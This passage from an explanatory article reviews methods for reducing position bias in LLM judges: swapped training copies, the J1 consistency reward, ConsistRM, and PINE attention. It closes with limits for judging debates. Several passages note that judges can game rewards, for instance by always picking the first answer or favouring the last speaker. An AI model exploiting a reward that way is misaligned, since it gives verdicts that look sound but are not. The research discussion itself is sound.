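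For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3,500 original examples, adding the swapped copies raised the share of consistent verdicts from 73.5% to 78.9% but barely changed agreement with GPT-4. Some of the gain may come from having more examples, because training on 10,000 examples without swapped copies raised consistency to 78.3%. Unlike new examples, though, swapped copies don't need further judgments from GPT-4.

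Swapping also reduces how much of the teacher's position bias the student learns. GPT-4 changed 14% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, so some of its labels were wrong because of the order. With swapping, each wrong label favours the first position in one copy of the pair and the second in the other. The student can still learn the wrong verdict on that pair, but not a general preference for one position. The largest JudgeLM, trained on 100,000 examples with this and two other techniques, was consistent on 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4.

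### Rewarding verdicts that hold in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further and made consistency part of the reward. They trained Llama models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several judgments and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Each of the 22,000 training pairs had a known better answer, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem paired with a wrong one.

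Let *g* be the better answer, *v*₁ the judge's choice in the first order and *v*₂ its choice after the swap. The reward is:

*R* = 1 if *v*₁ = *g* and *v*₂ = *g*, and *R* = 0 otherwise

An ordinary reward scores each order of the answers separately, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets as much reward as one that guesses. Under the consistency reward, always picking the first answer is the worst strategy.

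| Judge's behaviour | Average ordinary reward | Average consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses at random each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the better answer | 1 | 1 |

The next table shows the results for the model with 8 billion parameters. PPE Correctness is a collection of 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions.

| Judge | Right in both orders, PPE | Flip rate, PPE | Right in both orders, JudgeBench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
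|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Trained on both orders with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On the larger collection, adding the second order to the training data did not change the flip rate, while the consistency reward lowered it by eight points. However, the judge was no more accurate in either order taken alone. The share of pairs on which it was right in both orders rose by about five points, but the share on which it was right in neither also rose, from about 24% to 27%. The reward therefore made some errors consistent instead of correcting them. More than a quarter of the verdicts still depended on the order.

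Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score each answer alone, using only labels showing which answer in a pair was better. It gave the better answer the higher score on 53.8% of the PPE pairs and tied on 9.4%. A small judge therefore did better when trained to score answers separately than when trained to compare them consistently. With 70 billion parameters, both kinds of judge were 60.0% accurate on JudgeBench.

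### Trained judges in 2026

Some later methods don't reward consistency between orders, even when their names suggest they do. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains judges without human labels. The judge compares each pair eight times, and the method combines the average of these verdicts with the average of its labels from earlier training rounds to produce a new label. The judge receives a reward for agreeing with that label, and a small extra reward for explanations that resemble its other explanations of the same pair.

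The method seemed to reduce position bias, though it isn't obvious why, since a judge that always favours the first answer would agree with itself perfectly under this scheme. With Qwen3-4B, the share of RewardBench pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, while accuracy in a single order rose by only 1.7 points. If accuracy was the same in either order, the flip rate must have fallen from about 18% to 12%.

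*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order of the answers during reinforcement learning and reports stable results for its own judge. It also reports that other trained judges can be extremely sensitive to order. On one collection, reversing the answers lowered the accuracy of a judge called RRM-7B from 75.8% to 29.6%. Its average accuracy over the two orders was 52.7%, little better than guessing. An operator who downloads a specialised judge should run the swap test on it too.

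Training against a bias can also teach a model to do the opposite of what the cue suggests. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses a reward that discourages this. A model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 0.5 for following a wrong cue and loses 0.3 for rejecting a correct one.

### Attention without an order

Wang and colleagues, who traced position bias to the causal mask and the position encodings, also developed a method called PINE that changes both. It needs no training, but the operator must have the model's weights and be able to alter its code. With two answers, it works as follows:

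1. Each answer can draw on the whole of the other one. Normally only the second can draw on the first. Within an answer, each token still draws only on earlier tokens, so the order of the words keeps its meaning.
2. PINE assigns the answers new positions that don't depend on their places in the prompt. It calculates how much attention each answer would receive without position encodings, adjusts for length, and places the answer with the higher score closer. Tokens inside an answer always treat their own answer as the closest.
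3. The model does this in every layer and every attention head.

No step uses the original order, so swapping the answers can't change the output. Wang and colleagues prove this mathematically.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. The table shows results for the reasoning part of RewardBench.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
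| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with random ordering and report gains of eight to ten points in most cases. But a random mix of the two orders should score close to their average, and for both Llama models it scored lower than both orders. Compared with the average, PINE gained nothing with the smallest model and about four and six points with the other two. Across all of RewardBench, PINE's score differed from the average by less than one point for all three models. PINE therefore reliably removes the influence of order, but the judge's other errors mostly remain.

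Judging a pair with PINE took about twice as long as normal, roughly the same as judging in both orders. With 20 documents it took eight times as long, though Wang and colleagues hadn't optimised the code. PINE gives one verdict instead of two that may disagree, but judging in both orders works with any model, including those that companies offer only as a service.

Adding a judge without position bias to a discussion can also make its verdicts more consistent. When Ma and colleagues used a Qwen model with PINE as the critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench rose to 83.1% after three rounds, whereas it fell to 64.8% when the critic was a copy of GPT-4o-mini. Adding the same Qwen model with PINE to a meta-judge's pool made little difference.

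### Why these methods don't carry over to speeches

PINE suits Ada's and Ben's written statements about the high street, because neither answers the other. But in their debate, the order of the speeches shows who replied to whom. If the operator applied PINE to all the speeches, the model would have to infer from the wording alone that Ben's point about the closing time answered Ada's point about the car park. Numbering the speeches would restore the order, but it would also show the judge who spoke last. If the judge favours Ben because nobody answered his final rebuttal, removing the positions wouldn't help, since the rebuttal would still be unanswered.

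The consistency reward has a similar limit, because debaters make different arguments when a debate is held again in the opposite order. Rewarding the judge only for naming the same winner both times would train it to disregard those differences.

None of the studies of panels, training or PINE measured last-speaker preference, but a developer could adapt some of the training to debates. Changing the names or the label order doesn't change the speeches, so the judge should pick the same winner each time, and training can reward it for doing so. The same applies to swapping two speeches that the debaters wrote simultaneously.

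For debates where speakers take turns, the reward would have to come from careful human verdicts. The training set would also need equal numbers of debates won and lost by the last speaker. Otherwise the judge could earn rewards by favouring whoever spoke last, which would have matched the audience's verdict in about two thirds of the debates on debate.org.
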